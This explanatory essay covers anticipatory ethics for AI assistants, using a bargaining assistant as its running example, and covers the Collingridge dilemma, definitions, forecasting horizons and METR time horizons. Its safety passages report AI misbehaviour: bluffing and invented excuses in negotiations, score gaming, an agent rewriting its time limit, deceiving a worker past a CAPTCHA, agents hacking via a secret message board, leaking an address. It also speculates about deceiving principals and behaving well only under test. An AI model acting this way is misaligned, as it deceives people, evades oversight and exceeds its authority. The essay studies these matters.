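# How to Reason About AI Assistants That Do Not Yet Exist

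## Why anyone analyses assistants before they are built

Anticipatory ethics is the practice of identifying ethical issues in a technology before it is built or widely used, in order to influence how it develops. Ethicists applied it to nanotechnology in the 2000s and now apply it to quantum computing. They also apply it to AI assistants, which are programs that take a request in ordinary language and carry it out themselves. AI safety researchers study the same future systems because they want to prevent capable AI from causing harm. Both groups describe the system they expect, estimate its abilities, look for existing evidence, and draw conclusions that hold only under stated assumptions. They then evaluate the outcomes they predict, and years later they can compare those predictions with what happened.

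An assistant that buys, sells and bargains for its user without asking at each step will have chances to bluff. Suppose the user would pay $80 for a second-hand bicycle, the seller asks $75, and the assistant replies that its user can't afford more than $55. Plenty of people would say this when haggling without much guilt, but lawyers who negotiate for clients work under professional rules about what they may say. The developer has to decide before release whether the assistant may bluff, because training fixes much of its behaviour.

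In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week, with no human approving any deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) includes a negotiation over a folding bicycle. The buyer had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, so the agent made up a story about long walks and boots full of holes, and brought the price down from $75 to $65. This could be a joke, a bluff or a lie that cost the seller $10, and no convention existed to settle which. By October 2026 the company was looking for one. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while still honouring fair outcomes.

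### The Collingridge dilemma

The general difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, describes this as a knowledge problem early on and a power problem later. The loss of power is political as well as technical. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it as it is.

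Early on, a developer can change an assistant's policy on bluffing by retraining the model, but has little idea how millions of bluffing assistants would affect prices or trust between strangers. Ten years later there might be plenty of evidence, but by then sellers may have raised their asking prices because they expect every buyer's assistant to lie. No single developer could then easily fix the problem, because buyers with an honest assistant would pay more.

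Collingridge's own remedy was to keep technologies corrigible, meaning easy to correct later. De Jong raises three objections. First, designers need foresight to know which parts to keep flexible, so the knowledge problem returns. Second, flexibility tends to become just periodic review in practice. Third, some harms can't be corrected, as when a quantum computer breaks the codes that protect existing data. Software does look easy to correct, since a company can update every copy of an assistant overnight, but the update wouldn't change the sellers' habits.

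### What an advanced AI assistant is

The standard definition comes from Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report by 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research. An advanced AI assistant is an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations.

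"Agent" here means something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with a goal and some independence. The authors do not attribute beliefs or desires to it. A calculator works in a predetermined way, whereas an assistant booking a restaurant may ask about cuisine, check the calendar, search the web and fill in the booking form. An assistant acting for a user has what the authors call bounded autonomy, meaning that it chooses the means within goals the user sets. Users also have expectations beyond their instructions, which an assistant meets by avoiding actions that would surprise them and by checking in before it does something unusual. For example, someone who says "get me the bicycle cheaply" has given no instruction about lying, but might be startled to learn that the assistant invented a sob story.

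The definition describes what designers intend the system to do, so an assistant that ignores its user's wishes is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an assistant acts. The term is common in economics, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents as systems that act for human principals. The principal need not be the person typing. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot, whose principal was the airline, wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. In February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, cite the case as a sign of the liabilities of handing tasks to agents.

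An assistant is built on a large language model, which is first trained to predict text. Given the words "Someone opened the", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, high for "door" and low for "chair". A program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The resulting text is fluent but not directed at any particular task, so developers adapt the model. The simplest way is to put instructions in front of the text. Developers can also train the model further on examples of good conversations, or ask people to rate its replies, train a second model to predict the ratings, and adjust the first to produce replies with high predicted ratings.

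Tools are added last. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a card payment, and the software around it executes the command and adds the result to the text the model continues from. By repeating these steps, the model can complete an errand. In an example from Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, a user asks for a better mobile phone contract, and the assistant would fetch offers from a comparison site, choose one, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange payment of the cancellation fee.

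An assistant can learn to bluff without its developer intending it. The training text contains a lot of human haggling, and people who rate replies may prefer those that win the negotiation. In *Project Deal*, one agent arranging an outing with a colleague's dog excused its slow reply by claiming it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was role-playing a person online. A developer with no policy on false statements will still release an assistant with some tendency to make them.

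### From computer ethics to sociotechnical speculative ethics

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1985 that computers create policy vacuums, because they let people do things that no rule yet covers. Hans Jonas had already given a moral reason for trying to fill such gaps early. In a book published in English in 1984, he argued that human action now reaches much further than in earlier generations, so knowledge of its effects has become "a prime duty beyond anything claimed for it heretofore". Deborah Johnson combined the two concerns in a 2011 chapter on software agents and accountability. She used the term "anticipatory ethics" for looking for the points at which people can still intervene in a technology's development, and so rejected the idea that its course is already fixed.

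Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes two ways an ethicist can analyse a technology before it is built. The cautious approach considers only features that nearly every version of the technology will share, such as the radioactive waste that any form of nuclear power would produce. The bolder approach forecasts particular devices and uses, which reveals many more issues but carries a greater risk of error. Brey prefers forecasting, provided the forecasts are sound. The cautious approach can already show that any bargaining assistant must hold private information about its user, including the most that user would pay. Predicting how rival assistants would try to get that information requires forecasting.

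Gabriel and colleagues call this work sociotechnical speculative ethics. It is *speculative* because the technologies often don't exist yet, so it takes imagination, which they want to discipline with the best available evidence about the present. It is *sociotechnical* because it covers the machine, the way people and the machine affect each other, and the institutions around them, where they think a technology's moral character shows most fully. For example, an assistant that bluffs is a small matter between one buyer and one seller, but a much larger one when the market is full of such assistants. It is *ethics* because it asks what people ought to build, as well as what they are likely to build.

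The authors admit that their method cannot anticipate every consequence, that it reflects one moment in time, and that later monitoring will have to catch what they missed. They also say that subject experts did most of the writing, which leaves blind spots that consulting the affected people and running experiments could reduce. Their section on limitations doesn't mention that most of them worked for the same company, which builds assistants. I would add that as a limitation, since a developer's staff may find it easier to ask how to build an assistant well than whether to build it. Other critics doubt the whole enterprise. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, for one, objects that speculative ethics starts by asking what would happen if a technology arrived and ends up assuming that it will.

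### What safety researchers add

Safety researchers also worry that an assistant will do something other than what it should. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play a boat-racing computer game and found that it scored more by crashing repeatedly into objects worth points than by finishing the race. In another case, an AI research assistant facing a strict time limit tried to rewrite the code that imposed the limit. Each system had a goal that its makers had stated imperfectly and enough ability to find a route they hadn't thought of, so neither needed any ill will to behave this way.

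A more capable assistant has more ways to reach its goal, including deception. An assistant seeking the lowest price might deceive the seller, then deceive its own principal about having done so. A very capable one might behave well whenever it detected a test. That would worsen Collingridge's dilemma, because early evidence would be misleading as well as scarce. In July 2026, large groups of OpenAI's agents set up a secret message board and worked together to hack Hugging Face, an AI start-up. According to The Indian Express's *What a group of AI agents talked about*, the transcripts showed a ruthless determination to complete their assignments. A strong drive to finish the task would be enough to explain this, even if the agents had no ambitions of their own.

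Some safety researchers go much further and expect sufficiently capable AI to end human life unless someone makes a profound discovery first. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that this view attributes the outcome to the machine's properties alone, regardless of the society it enters. His objection gives reason to doubt confident forecasts of doom, but much less reason to dismiss the narrower worry that an agent could take a forbidden shortcut and people could notice too late.

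### When anticipation is most needed

Lazar defends anticipatory ethics in general, and in 2025 proposed four conditions under which it matters most: technical progress is fast, the path from research to widespread use is short, some possible outcomes are much better than others, and people have ways to influence them. He defends it only for futures we can reasonably understand from present knowledge, a range he calls the technological horizon.

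**Progress is clearly fast.** In 2023, testers examined whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out machines. The model could list the steps but couldn't carry them out unaided, though with hints from the testers it apparently deceived a human worker into solving one for it. In the autumn of 2026, a free consumer app will phone a company and haggle over a subscription.

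One reason to analyse assistants before they are built is that research may reach users quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, however, that research results take a long time to become products, and that products take longer still to change how people live and work, because organisations, habits and laws adapt slowly. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around them. If AI is similar, society has more time to watch and respond. Lazar answers that AI arrives through software that billions of people already have, so deploying it can take no more than an update, at least in some sectors.

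The evidence from 2026 supports both sides, on different points. Adoption was fast. Meta's agent, Muse, passed 500,000 users in its first week in September, and NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created one within a month and a half. But Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* notes that DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents, and that Amazon blocked Muse shortly after its release. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as the company's employees. It also found that even at Anthropic, a very eager adopter, human attention had become the bottleneck, since reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the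 working week.

So the software spreads in weeks, but people become willing or able to let it act alone much more slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is time to study unsupervised bargaining. There is little time to decide how an assistant should behave when it haggles, though, because millions of people already have one that can.

The possible outcomes vary widely. Lazar's examples are economic growth ten times faster than now and computer networks that nobody can defend. The same is true of the bargaining assistant. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studied more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, told the Financial Times that such tools could give people who can't afford a professional negotiator similar expertise, or could widen inequality if only the rich have the best systems. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*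 predicts a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. The worse outcomes might also be hard to notice. In *Project Deal*, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as fair as others rated theirs.

AI developers can shape how their systems behave, and Lazar counts this as an unusual advantage. Anthropic, for example, is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and whether the agent should carry a digitally signed statement of the user's instructions and the rules it must follow. An ethicist who studied human cloning could advise on whether to allow it but could hardly adjust the process to suit human values.

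There are ways to influence how assistants behave, then, but developers control most of them. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees' agents traded books, found that the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that, on the experiment's scale, agents told to be ruthless scored 0.02 points higher than agents told to cooperate, while using a stronger model added 0.12. These figures measure success in trading and don't show that an agent would disregard an instruction never to bluff, so users may still have that form of control. The law offers them less for now. Clubic points out that French law has governed people who act in another's name since 1804, but an AI agent is not a person, and the companies write the rules until legislation arrives.

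### What exists in December 2026

Most of the 2024 definition now describes products on the market. Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, asked Muse to clear out his old emails. It found that shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale for less, and suggested asking for a price match. When the shop refused, Muse drafted a request for a one-time courtesy exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. Muse later cancelled one of his subscriptions by phone and negotiated another down, which saves him about $500 a year. These tasks cover the parts of the definition about natural language, planning, acting for a user and working across several domains.

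Assistants are less certain to act as expected. Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive steps such as a purchase, but one user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

Assistants that buy, sell and bargain without asking at each step are not yet ordinary products. Shoppers trust agents much less at the checkout. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can now shop from start to finish, but the user approves the payment, and the feature is open only to a limited number of subscribers in the United States. The company plans to add spending limits and advance approval, which would bring the agents much closer to buying independently. Anthropic has tested fully independent agents internally, but in a footnote to the *Project Deal* write-up it says that this is not how it thinks agents should work in the real world.

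Two larger parts of what Gabriel and colleagues imagined do not exist at all. One is a single assistant that a person trusts for years with their whole life, including long-term plans and the choice of goals. Muse is three months old, so nobody has that kind of history with it. Lindsey gave it his credit card but not his bank account. His caution is understandable, since Wells Fargo, for example, holds customers solely responsible for whatever an agent does with their login details.

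The other is a population of assistants that deal with each other on behalf of different principals. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of such agents to emerge unplanned and operate at speeds beyond direct human oversight. For now agents deal mainly with people, one at a time. When an investor in New York let 14 of them meet in a chatroom in September, she limited the session to 30 minutes and barred them from posting links. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy". Agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting equals with separate goals, as two assistants haggling over a bicycle would.

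## Defining the assistant and choosing how far ahead to look

Before gathering evidence about a bargaining assistant, an analyst has to decide what counts as one, whether to reason about every version or about particular products, and how much of the surrounding world may change. These decisions can settle the conclusion in advance, for example if the analyst assumes that the assistant never makes mistakes or that sellers will stay as trusting as they are now.

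### What counts as an assistant

People picture assistants in incompatible ways. Some think of a separate agent that does jobs for its user. Others think of an assistant as part of the user's own mind, like the notebook that serves as memory for a patient with Alzheimer's disease in a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. The choice affects what safety means, because a notebook can contain a wrong price, but a separate agent can also make the payment. Gabriel and colleagues chose the separate agent, and then made three decisions about what kind of definition to write.

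Gabriel and colleagues decided to engineer a concept of an assistant instead of analysing the word. Analysing it would mean studying how people use "assistant" and looking for conditions that assistants meet and other things don't, while engineering a concept means asking what the word should mean, given what we need it for. They compare the everyday idea of chance with the mathematician's probability measure, a function that gives each event a number from 0 to 1 and adds up correctly across events that can't happen together. Someone with only the everyday idea might think that a bicycle has a 70% chance of selling today and a 50% chance of not selling. The mathematical concept rules this out, since the two numbers have to add up to 100%.

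Analyzing how people use the word "agent" is a poor way to define it, because usage hasn't settled. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found people using the word for everything from a program that answers a single prompt to a customer support system that works through many steps. More than a year later, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) still found no agreement on whether an agent needs tools, planning or control over its own next step. An ethicist who accepted everything called an agent would have to group a chatbot that drafts an offer for the user to send with a program that sends the offer and pays, and so couldn't give one answer to whether agents should need permission to spend money.

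The right definition also depends on the purpose. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications* uses a minimal one, a component that takes a prompt and gives a response, with or without tools. This is suitable for describing how software fits together, but it doesn't help decide who should pay when an assistant buys the wrong thing.

Conclusions about an engineered concept apply only to the things that meet its definition. A reader who learns that "assistants" carry some risk will probably think of the one on their phone, which may not meet the definition. The best way to prevent this confusion is to state the definition early and keep to it. In the talk *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar gives the same advice about the much-disputed term "artificial general intelligence": "just spell it out up front".

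Gabriel and colleagues also defined assistants by function, the job their designers intend them to do, rather than by capability, what they can do. They had human jobs in mind. A sales assistant is someone who is supposed to recommend products to customers, and one who does it badly is still a sales assistant. A capability definition gives odd results when something goes wrong. Suppose an assistant is any system that carries out tasks as its user expects. A system that sent an email its user didn't want would then not be an assistant. A researcher who defined bargaining assistants this way could truthfully report that none had ever overpaid, because any that overpaid would not count as an assistant.

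A functional definition also helps distinguish kinds of failure. An assistant that pays $95 for a bicycle advertised at $75 is malfunctioning. An assistant that gets the bicycle for $65 by inventing a hard-luck story achieves the intended result in a way its designers may not have intended, which Gabriel and colleagues call functioning improperly. A capability test that recorded only the final price would count the second assistant as a success.

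A functional definition is weak where it relies on designers' intentions, which outsiders often can't see. A company might release a general-purpose model and a payment tool, and millions of people might use them to haggle, although nobody at the company intended that use. One remedy is to look at the intentions of whoever configured the system. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications* offers some support for this, since it treats an agent's instructions as what defines it and the underlying model as replaceable. The relevant designer might then be a shop or the user.

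The last decision was to keep the definition morally neutral. Gabriel and colleagues chose this because nobody yet has a well-developed account of how assistants ought to behave, and because reasonable people disagree about which goals assistants may pursue. A neutral definition lets those people argue about the same thing. If the definition had instead said that an assistant's function is to promote its user's well-being, or to help the user make better choices, an agent built to keep its user shopping would not count as an assistant, and the answer to "Are assistants meant to be good for their users?" would be yes by definition.

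The definition contains an "ought", because assistants ought to act in line with their users' expectations. But this is the sense in which a tool such as a lockpick ought to open locks, whoever owns it, so a fraudster's assistant that does what the fraudster expects meets the definition. The definition is still not entirely neutral, because it mentions the user and leaves out the seller on the other side of the bargain. Gabriel and colleagues bring in the seller's interests later, when they discuss what assistants should be aligned with. An analyst who forgot that later discussion would tend to judge a bluff only by whether the buyer minded.

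### Shared features or particular forecasts

Once the class is clear, an ethicist can choose between two approaches that Brey describes. The generic approach studies what all members of the class will share, and the forecasting approach predicts which members will appear. The generic approach can reveal moral objections as well as hazards such as radioactive waste. For example, people knew from the start that genetic technology would alter genetic material, and some objected to that in itself. A forecaster makes a more specific prediction, for instance that nanotechnology will lead to particles that deliver drugs to one part of the body and that doctors will use them widely. The ethicist then asks what could go wrong in the clinic.

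How much the generic approach reveals depends on how the assistant is defined. An assistant needs to know its user's top price only if it bargains without asking the user; otherwise, the user doesn't have to disclose it. An assistant that bargains without asking also commits the user's money, which raises the question of who pays for a mistake. Neither point requires guessing how good AI will be in 2030.

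But some of the most serious issues aren't generic. Brey thinks that any fundamental problems with nuclear technology probably matter less than the specific problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. With bargaining assistants, the worst outcomes might include sellers' assistants that learn to keep prices high together, or poorer buyers having weaker models. Both depend on which products companies sell and who buys them.

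To predict such things, Brey recommends first asking engineers, who are the best source on the technology itself. For products and uses, ethicists should start with existing studies and then consult forecasters, historians, sociologists of technology and marketing experts. If that isn't enough, they should do their own study, considering how the new technique could combine with others, looking for uses that meet a real demand, and varying the kind of user and the setting. Even science fiction can supply ideas, as long as someone checks whether they are feasible. Brey criticises a European project called ETICA for relying too readily on what governments, companies and academics had written about future technologies, much of which wasn't based on any forecasting method.

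For a forecast product to arrive, it must be technically feasible, affordable, needed and accepted by society. An analyst who is 80% sure of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% sure (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that the product will arrive as described. Each further detail lowers the figure, so a vivid scenario can be less likely than a vague one even when it feels more convincing.

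Published forecasts fill only part of the gap. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), most methods predict when an AI system will first demonstrate some ability, and fewer deal directly with deployment or social change. An ethicist needs the second kind more. Trend data may show when an assistant will be able to negotiate as well as a professional, but not whether people will trust it with a bank card.

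It can be possible to choose sensibly between policies even when nobody can say which future is most likely. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (x-risk means the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) recommends adding scenario planning to forecasting, which means testing a strategy against several possible futures. A developer considering a ban on bluffing could ask how the ban would work if 5% of sellers had assistants, and again if 80% did. If honest assistants did tolerably well in both markets, the developer wouldn't need to know which was coming.

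It is hard to make reliable forecasts about a product that depends on people's trust. A cautious analyst would establish the generic issues first, since almost no error about the future would invalidate them, and then add each forecast separately with its own probability. That way, a wrong prediction about sellers' assistants wouldn't undermine the conclusion about private prices.

### How far ahead to look

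A forecast also needs a limit on how far ahead it looks. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, set out to study how agents built on language models would change society over the next five to ten years. A year later he replaced the number of years with the technological horizon, a limit set by what we now know about AI systems and about our social, political and economic structures.

The AI system must therefore be a plausible extension of existing systems, and the society receiving it must be roughly today's. Lazar explains that if the system is purely imaginary, few rules constrain speculation about it, and nobody can do much to influence it short of stopping AI research altogether. An analyst who starts from a purely imaginary society has to invent a whole world as well as predict what AI would do to it.

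This leaves a wide range of futures open. Agents might stall for years because they can perform tasks impressively in demonstrations but not reliably. They might learn to do nearly everything on a computer that a competent person can do, or they might surpass humans in every respect. Lazar thinks one could make a case for almost any division of probability among the three. He includes them all within the horizon, so an ethicist can ask what each would do to society without first deciding which is coming. For example, agents will arrive in an economy where a few large platforms already have a lot of power over their users. Lazar expects this to concentrate power further, whether or not platforms end up controlling everyone's agent.

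In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a different way to limit speculation. He wanted to know what people should do about transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every part of society. He found it hard to recommend anything, because actions that would help under one theory of the future would do harm under another. So he suggested assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's and working out the best response, an approach he called nearcasting.

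In Karnofsky's main scenario, the leaders of an imaginary company, Magma, have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within a year. They train it with methods like those of 2022, in which people approve or disapprove of what the system does on many tasks. Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months to make its system safer without a less careful rival overtaking it. AI has many new commercial uses by this point, but the economy isn't yet growing explosively and researchers still can't see much of what happens inside a model. These details let Karnofsky ask practical questions, such as what tests Magma should run before it deploys anything.

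Karnofsky gives several reasons for spending time on a scenario that probably won't happen exactly as described. It provides a starting point for asking how things would differ if transformative AI arrived later. If transformative AI comes soon, the assumptions will be closest to the truth and people will have the least time to think, so advance work will be most useful. Analysts can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their advice changes, though he doesn't consider this a good way of learning from experience.

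Lazar and Karnofsky both hold society nearly constant to change fewer things at once, but they use the assumption differently. Lazar uses it to decide which futures deserve analysis. If we had good reason to expect a society we couldn't understand, he would consider detailed work on it unjustified. Karnofsky expects the real society to differ from today's, but he assumes a familiar one to make the problem manageable. A nearcast can therefore be useful even when its assumptions are improbable, as long as nobody mistakes it for a prediction.

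Someone nearcasting and Lazar would approach a bargaining assistant in the next few years in much the same way. Both would describe an improved version of present assistants and place it in the present market. They would disagree about more powerful systems. Someone nearcasting could imagine an assistant that negotiates better than any human and place it in the market of 2026. Lazar would first ask whether we know enough about such a system, and the market it would enter, to say anything useful.

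### A world that will not hold still

One objection to Karnofsky's scenario is that a world on the verge of transformative AI would not look like ours. He counts economic growth above 30% a year as explosive. That is roughly ten times the present global rate, and it would double the economy in under three years. It is hard to believe that the AI systems built just before the transformative one would leave society almost unchanged. Karnofsky accepts this, saying that his assumptions imply a very rapid jump from a familiar world to a radically different one, and that this is a key way in which reality will probably differ from his scenario.

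Lazar has a version of the same problem. In 2025 he argued that transformative AI is probably within the technological horizon because it would probably resemble present systems in its design and come from the companies now in the lead, and because the world was still comparatively stable in its main outlines despite that year's turmoil. In his later talk, he describes liberal democratic institutions as sliding into mutually reinforcing crises, and says that by the end of the 2030s we might no longer be able to use networked computers. It is much harder to assume that a society in that condition will stay the same. If the talk is right, the horizon may be closer than the 2025 argument suggested, even though AI itself has become easier to foresee.

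The objection is strongest against distant or very powerful systems. For a bargaining assistant in 2028, it makes more sense to ask which parts of the world will stay the same. Contract law will probably change little in two years. Marketplace rules change faster, as Amazon showed when it quickly blocked Muse. Sellers' habits could change within months once buyers' assistants become common, so an analyst who held them constant would miss the effect being studied.

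Analysts can also relax the assumptions one at a time, as Karnofsky planned to do, but this can miss changes that matter only in combination. Suppose sellers begin to use assistants, and the company that runs the marketplace begins to supply assistants to buyers. Each change alone might be harmless, but together they could leave one company holding the private prices of both sides. Nobody can vary every pair of assumptions, so the analyst has to guess which ones are likely to interact.

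Others have complained about the word "nearcasting". Karnofsky took it from nowcasting, in particular FiveThirtyEight's projection of who would win an election held today. One early reader objected that a nowcast has a record of success and a real election to check it against, while a nearcast of transformative AI has neither. The reader proposed a plainer name, "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis".

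The complaint about the name is fair, since a newcomer could easily mistake a nearcast, which is a conditional story, for a cautious forecast. It is a weaker objection to the method, because Karnofsky doesn't claim a record of success. He admits that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, that good natural science deserves far more trust, and that any nearcast will probably look silly in some respects later. But he argues that earlier futurists rarely used practices such as attaching numerical probabilities to their predictions, so their failures don't show how well a careful attempt would do.

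He also thinks some predictions are more worth making than others. We can reasonably expect the average global temperature to rise over the coming decades, but it is very difficult to predict whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. Similarly, he generally trusts predictions about what technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products will be popular. This is awkward for anyone studying assistants, who can say fairly safely that a cheap assistant will soon be able to haggle competently over a bicycle, but much less safely how many people will let it.

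### Looking past the familiar world

Lazar describes three ways to study transformative AI that take progressively greater risks.

**Criticising a developer's own vision.** The most cautious approach is to take a future that a company says it wants and ask whether it would be acceptable on the company's own terms, which doesn't require the critic to predict anything. Lazar's example is a laboratory that promises safe superintelligence without having considered how the public would control it. Such a system could be perfectly safe and still be bad for democracy, because people would no longer govern their own lives. If a developer promised every household an expert negotiator, a critic could ask what would happen to sellers who don't have one. This method can't identify dangers in futures that no company has described.

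An ethicist can also ask which parts of our present theories would stop working, without predicting how events will unfold. Lazar points out that moral and political theories generally assume that people are roughly equal in ability, vulnerable to one another and dependent on one another. AI agents that counted as persons could copy themselves, merge or divide, and people with very powerful AI might no longer be anyone's rough equals. For bargaining, an ethicist could ask why we tolerate bluffing. One reason may be that each side can bluff only so often, because haggling takes time and liars get a bad reputation locally. An assistant that could haggle with 10,000 sellers in an afternoon, under a new account each time, would remove both limits. That wouldn't prove bluffing wrong, but one reason for tolerating it might no longer apply.

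**Explaining the transition.** The most ambitious way to look ahead is to develop a moral or political theory for a society with transformative AI. Lazar thinks that anyone who tries should explain how AI would turn present institutions into new ones, and not merely imagine life ten years afterwards. Critics can then test each step of the explanation. For example, buyers' assistants might bluff so often that sellers stop believing any stated limit. Sellers might then refuse to haggle, and marketplaces might start to verify offers. A critic could agree that sellers would stop believing buyers but doubt that they would refuse to haggle. Critics couldn't separate those steps if the theory described only a future market without haggling.

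Holding most things other than the AI constant is usually safer, but Lazar notes that this may be riskier for transformative AI if the technology will affect everything. Holding them constant still makes sense when analyzing a single kind of product over a few years.

### Specifying the bargaining assistant

A useful specification separates what the assistant can do from what it may do. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) makes this distinction for shopping agents. It defines φ(p, u), which measures from 0 to 1 how well a product p suits a user u, and π(p, e, u), the most the agent may appropriately do without asking, given the evidence e about the product, its price, the returns policy and so on. The possible values of π are don't buy, confirm first and buy automatically. The dangerous case is a high φ with a low π. For example, a bicycle may be exactly what the user wants, but the listing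 doesn't mention whether the frame is cracked, and an assistant that treated preference as permission would buy it anyway.

Existing products can sometimes do more than their users have permitted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permissions policy, but that users couldn't set such a policy for its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. In that mode it opened Gmail without asking, though it would otherwise have needed permission. Asking more often only partly solves the problem, because users start to ignore repeated requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes an alternative in which the user reviews a whole plan at the start and can interrupt it later. A bargaining assistant needs something similar, since asking for approval of every counter-offer would defeat its purpose.

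The specification must also identify the principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts any person or AI system that makes the initial request as a user, so an assistant that asks another agent for a delivery quote becomes that agent's user. The principal is easier to identify by asking who keeps control. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the principal is whoever can still revoke or override the agent's goals, so a self-driving car is a delegate as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that an agent's authority comes from the account holder and is limited to what that person permits.

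*Project Deal* gives some idea of realistic sums. Anthropic gave each participant's agent $100, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that the money came as gift cards, so an agent that spent badly couldn't have spent anyone's savings. A public service would need a similar cap.

We can define the bargaining assistant as a subscription service that a large AI developer sells to adults in the United States. It can search online marketplaces, write to buyers and sellers, make and accept binding offers, and pay from a separate account that its user funds with at most $300 a month. It has no access to the user's bank account or email. For items on a list that the user has approved, it may agree to pay up to $100 without asking if the listing meets the user's stated requirements. It asks before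 buying anything more expensive or less certain to meet them, and it never buys medicines, weapons or financial products. It may also sell things that the user has listed, at or above a minimum price. Its only principal is the user, who can read every message, change the limits and stop it at any time. It trades second-hand household goods with private individuals, some of whom have assistants from the same developer or a rival. The period runs from January 2027 to December 2029. We assume that contract and consumer law, payment systems, the ownership of the main marketplaces and the basic method of building assistants from language models stay as they were in December 2026. The assistant's negotiating skill, the share of other traders who use assistants and the developer's policy on bluffing may vary.

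Some of the figures are arbitrary, and another analyst could reasonably choose a limit of $200. The point of fixing them is that a later argument can't change them without saying so. Several signs suggest that a specification is failing at this:

- The system gains abilities whenever the argument needs them. An assistant might be persuasive enough to fool any seller on one page, and on the next too simple to recognise an obvious fraud. Real systems can be uneven in this way, but the analyst should then say so at the start and give evidence.
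- Only one side adapts. Buyers have the assistants of 2029 while sellers and marketplaces behave as they did in 2026.
- The assistant can spend money in some way that the permissions don't mention, and the analysis treats whatever it can do as authorised.
- The principal changes without notice, so that the assistant serves its user when it haggles and its developer when it recommends a shop.
- The idea of what is feasible comes from advertising or films. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends scientific and technical publications as the most reliable basis, and warns that biased ideas about feasible systems lead to unrealistic scenarios and distort decisions in the present.
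- The list of things held constant includes the thing in dispute. If the law can't change by assumption, a finding that the law has failed to keep up tells us nothing.
- There is no end date, so the analyst can always reply to a failed prediction that it hasn't happened yet.

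## Estimating what the assistant will be able to do

The specification left the bargaining assistant's skill free to vary between 2027 and 2029. Analysts usually narrow that range by finding a quantity that researchers have measured many times and extrapolating the trend.

### METR's time horizon

The trend people extrapolate most often is in models' time horizons, which come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a given chance of success. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than that, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended.

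METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each must make sense without background knowledge of a project, and a computer must be able to score the result. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow worker than an ordinary average is. For some tasks, METR has only estimated times. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, it had timed people on 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

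Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. One way to write it is

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, T is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When T equals H, the chance is exactly one half.

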